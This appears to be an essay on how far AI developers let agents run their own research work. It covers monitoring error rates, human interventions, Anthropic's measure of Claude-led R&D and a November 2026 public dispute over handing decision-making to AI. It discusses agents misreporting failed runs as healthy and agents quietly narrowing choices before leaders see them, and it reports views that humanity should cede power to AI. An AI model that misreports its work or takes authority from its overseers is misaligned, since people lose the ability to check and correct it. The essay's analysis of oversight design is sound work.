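Most monitoring requires only permission to read, so a wrong answer changes nothing by itself, but the failures are easier to miss. With 200 monitoring tasks a week, an agent that is right 79% of the time would get 42 of them wrong, and a training run that it wrongly reports as healthy may use thousands of processors for another day before anyone looks. Fixed alarms on a few measurements can catch the most obvious failures. The developer could also let the agent pause a run on its own, since staff can usually resume from the last saved state, and have a person decide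 whether to restart it.

Researchers can't watch everything the agents do, because in October agents did about 46 hours of work per researcher each day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. People at OpenAI still step in on long tasks. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The argument that people have better ideas may not last either. OpenAI's interviewees complained about agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights, and one researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead. A company that keeps people in charge only because they are better at research would have to give up the policy when that stops being true. It would still need evidence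 that agents cannot alter, however good the agents' ideas became.

### What other developers have said

Anthropic has described a similar division of labour in day-to-day engineering. In one case recounted by The Rundown AI, its model Claude diagnosed and fixed a broken pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

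Published safety policies deal with larger decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their shared commitments, including conditions for halting development and internal and external oversight. A commitment to stop if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready does not specify whether an agent may restart a failed evaluation at night. A developer needs both kinds of rule, and the rules for running evaluations affect the commitment to stop, because the developer would learn from the evaluations that the ability had appeared.

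In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about transferring much more authority to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

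Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

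Both accounts can be accurate. Some employees may hold a view that the chief executive rejects, and remarks about life-critical decisions may refer to tasks like driving. Wang and Altman also run competing AI businesses, and their companies delegate a lot of work to software, so "humans in charge" distinguishes the companies less clearly than the argument implies.

Handing over decisions to AI could be harder to reverse than letting an agent fix an outage alone, though the argument for both is that a better decision-maker does worse if it has to wait for a poorer one. After an outage, an operator can withdraw the agent's permissions, restore a backup and go back to manual work. A society that had given AI the power to govern might have no one left with the authority to take it back. Amodei's distinction puts the line in a reasonable place, because in a driving task a person chooses the destination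 and can check the result.

Model development is hard to divide into tasks and decisions. Restarting a crashed training run is clearly a task. But suppose agents handle a thousand such tasks over several months, choosing which experiments to repeat, ending runs that look unpromising and summarizing the results. The company's leaders then choose between two candidate models. They have final authority over the release, but the agents have already eliminated eight other candidates that no person examined. A developer could reopen some of those choices by having researchers rerun a few of the abandoned experiments themselves, on machines the agents cannot access.
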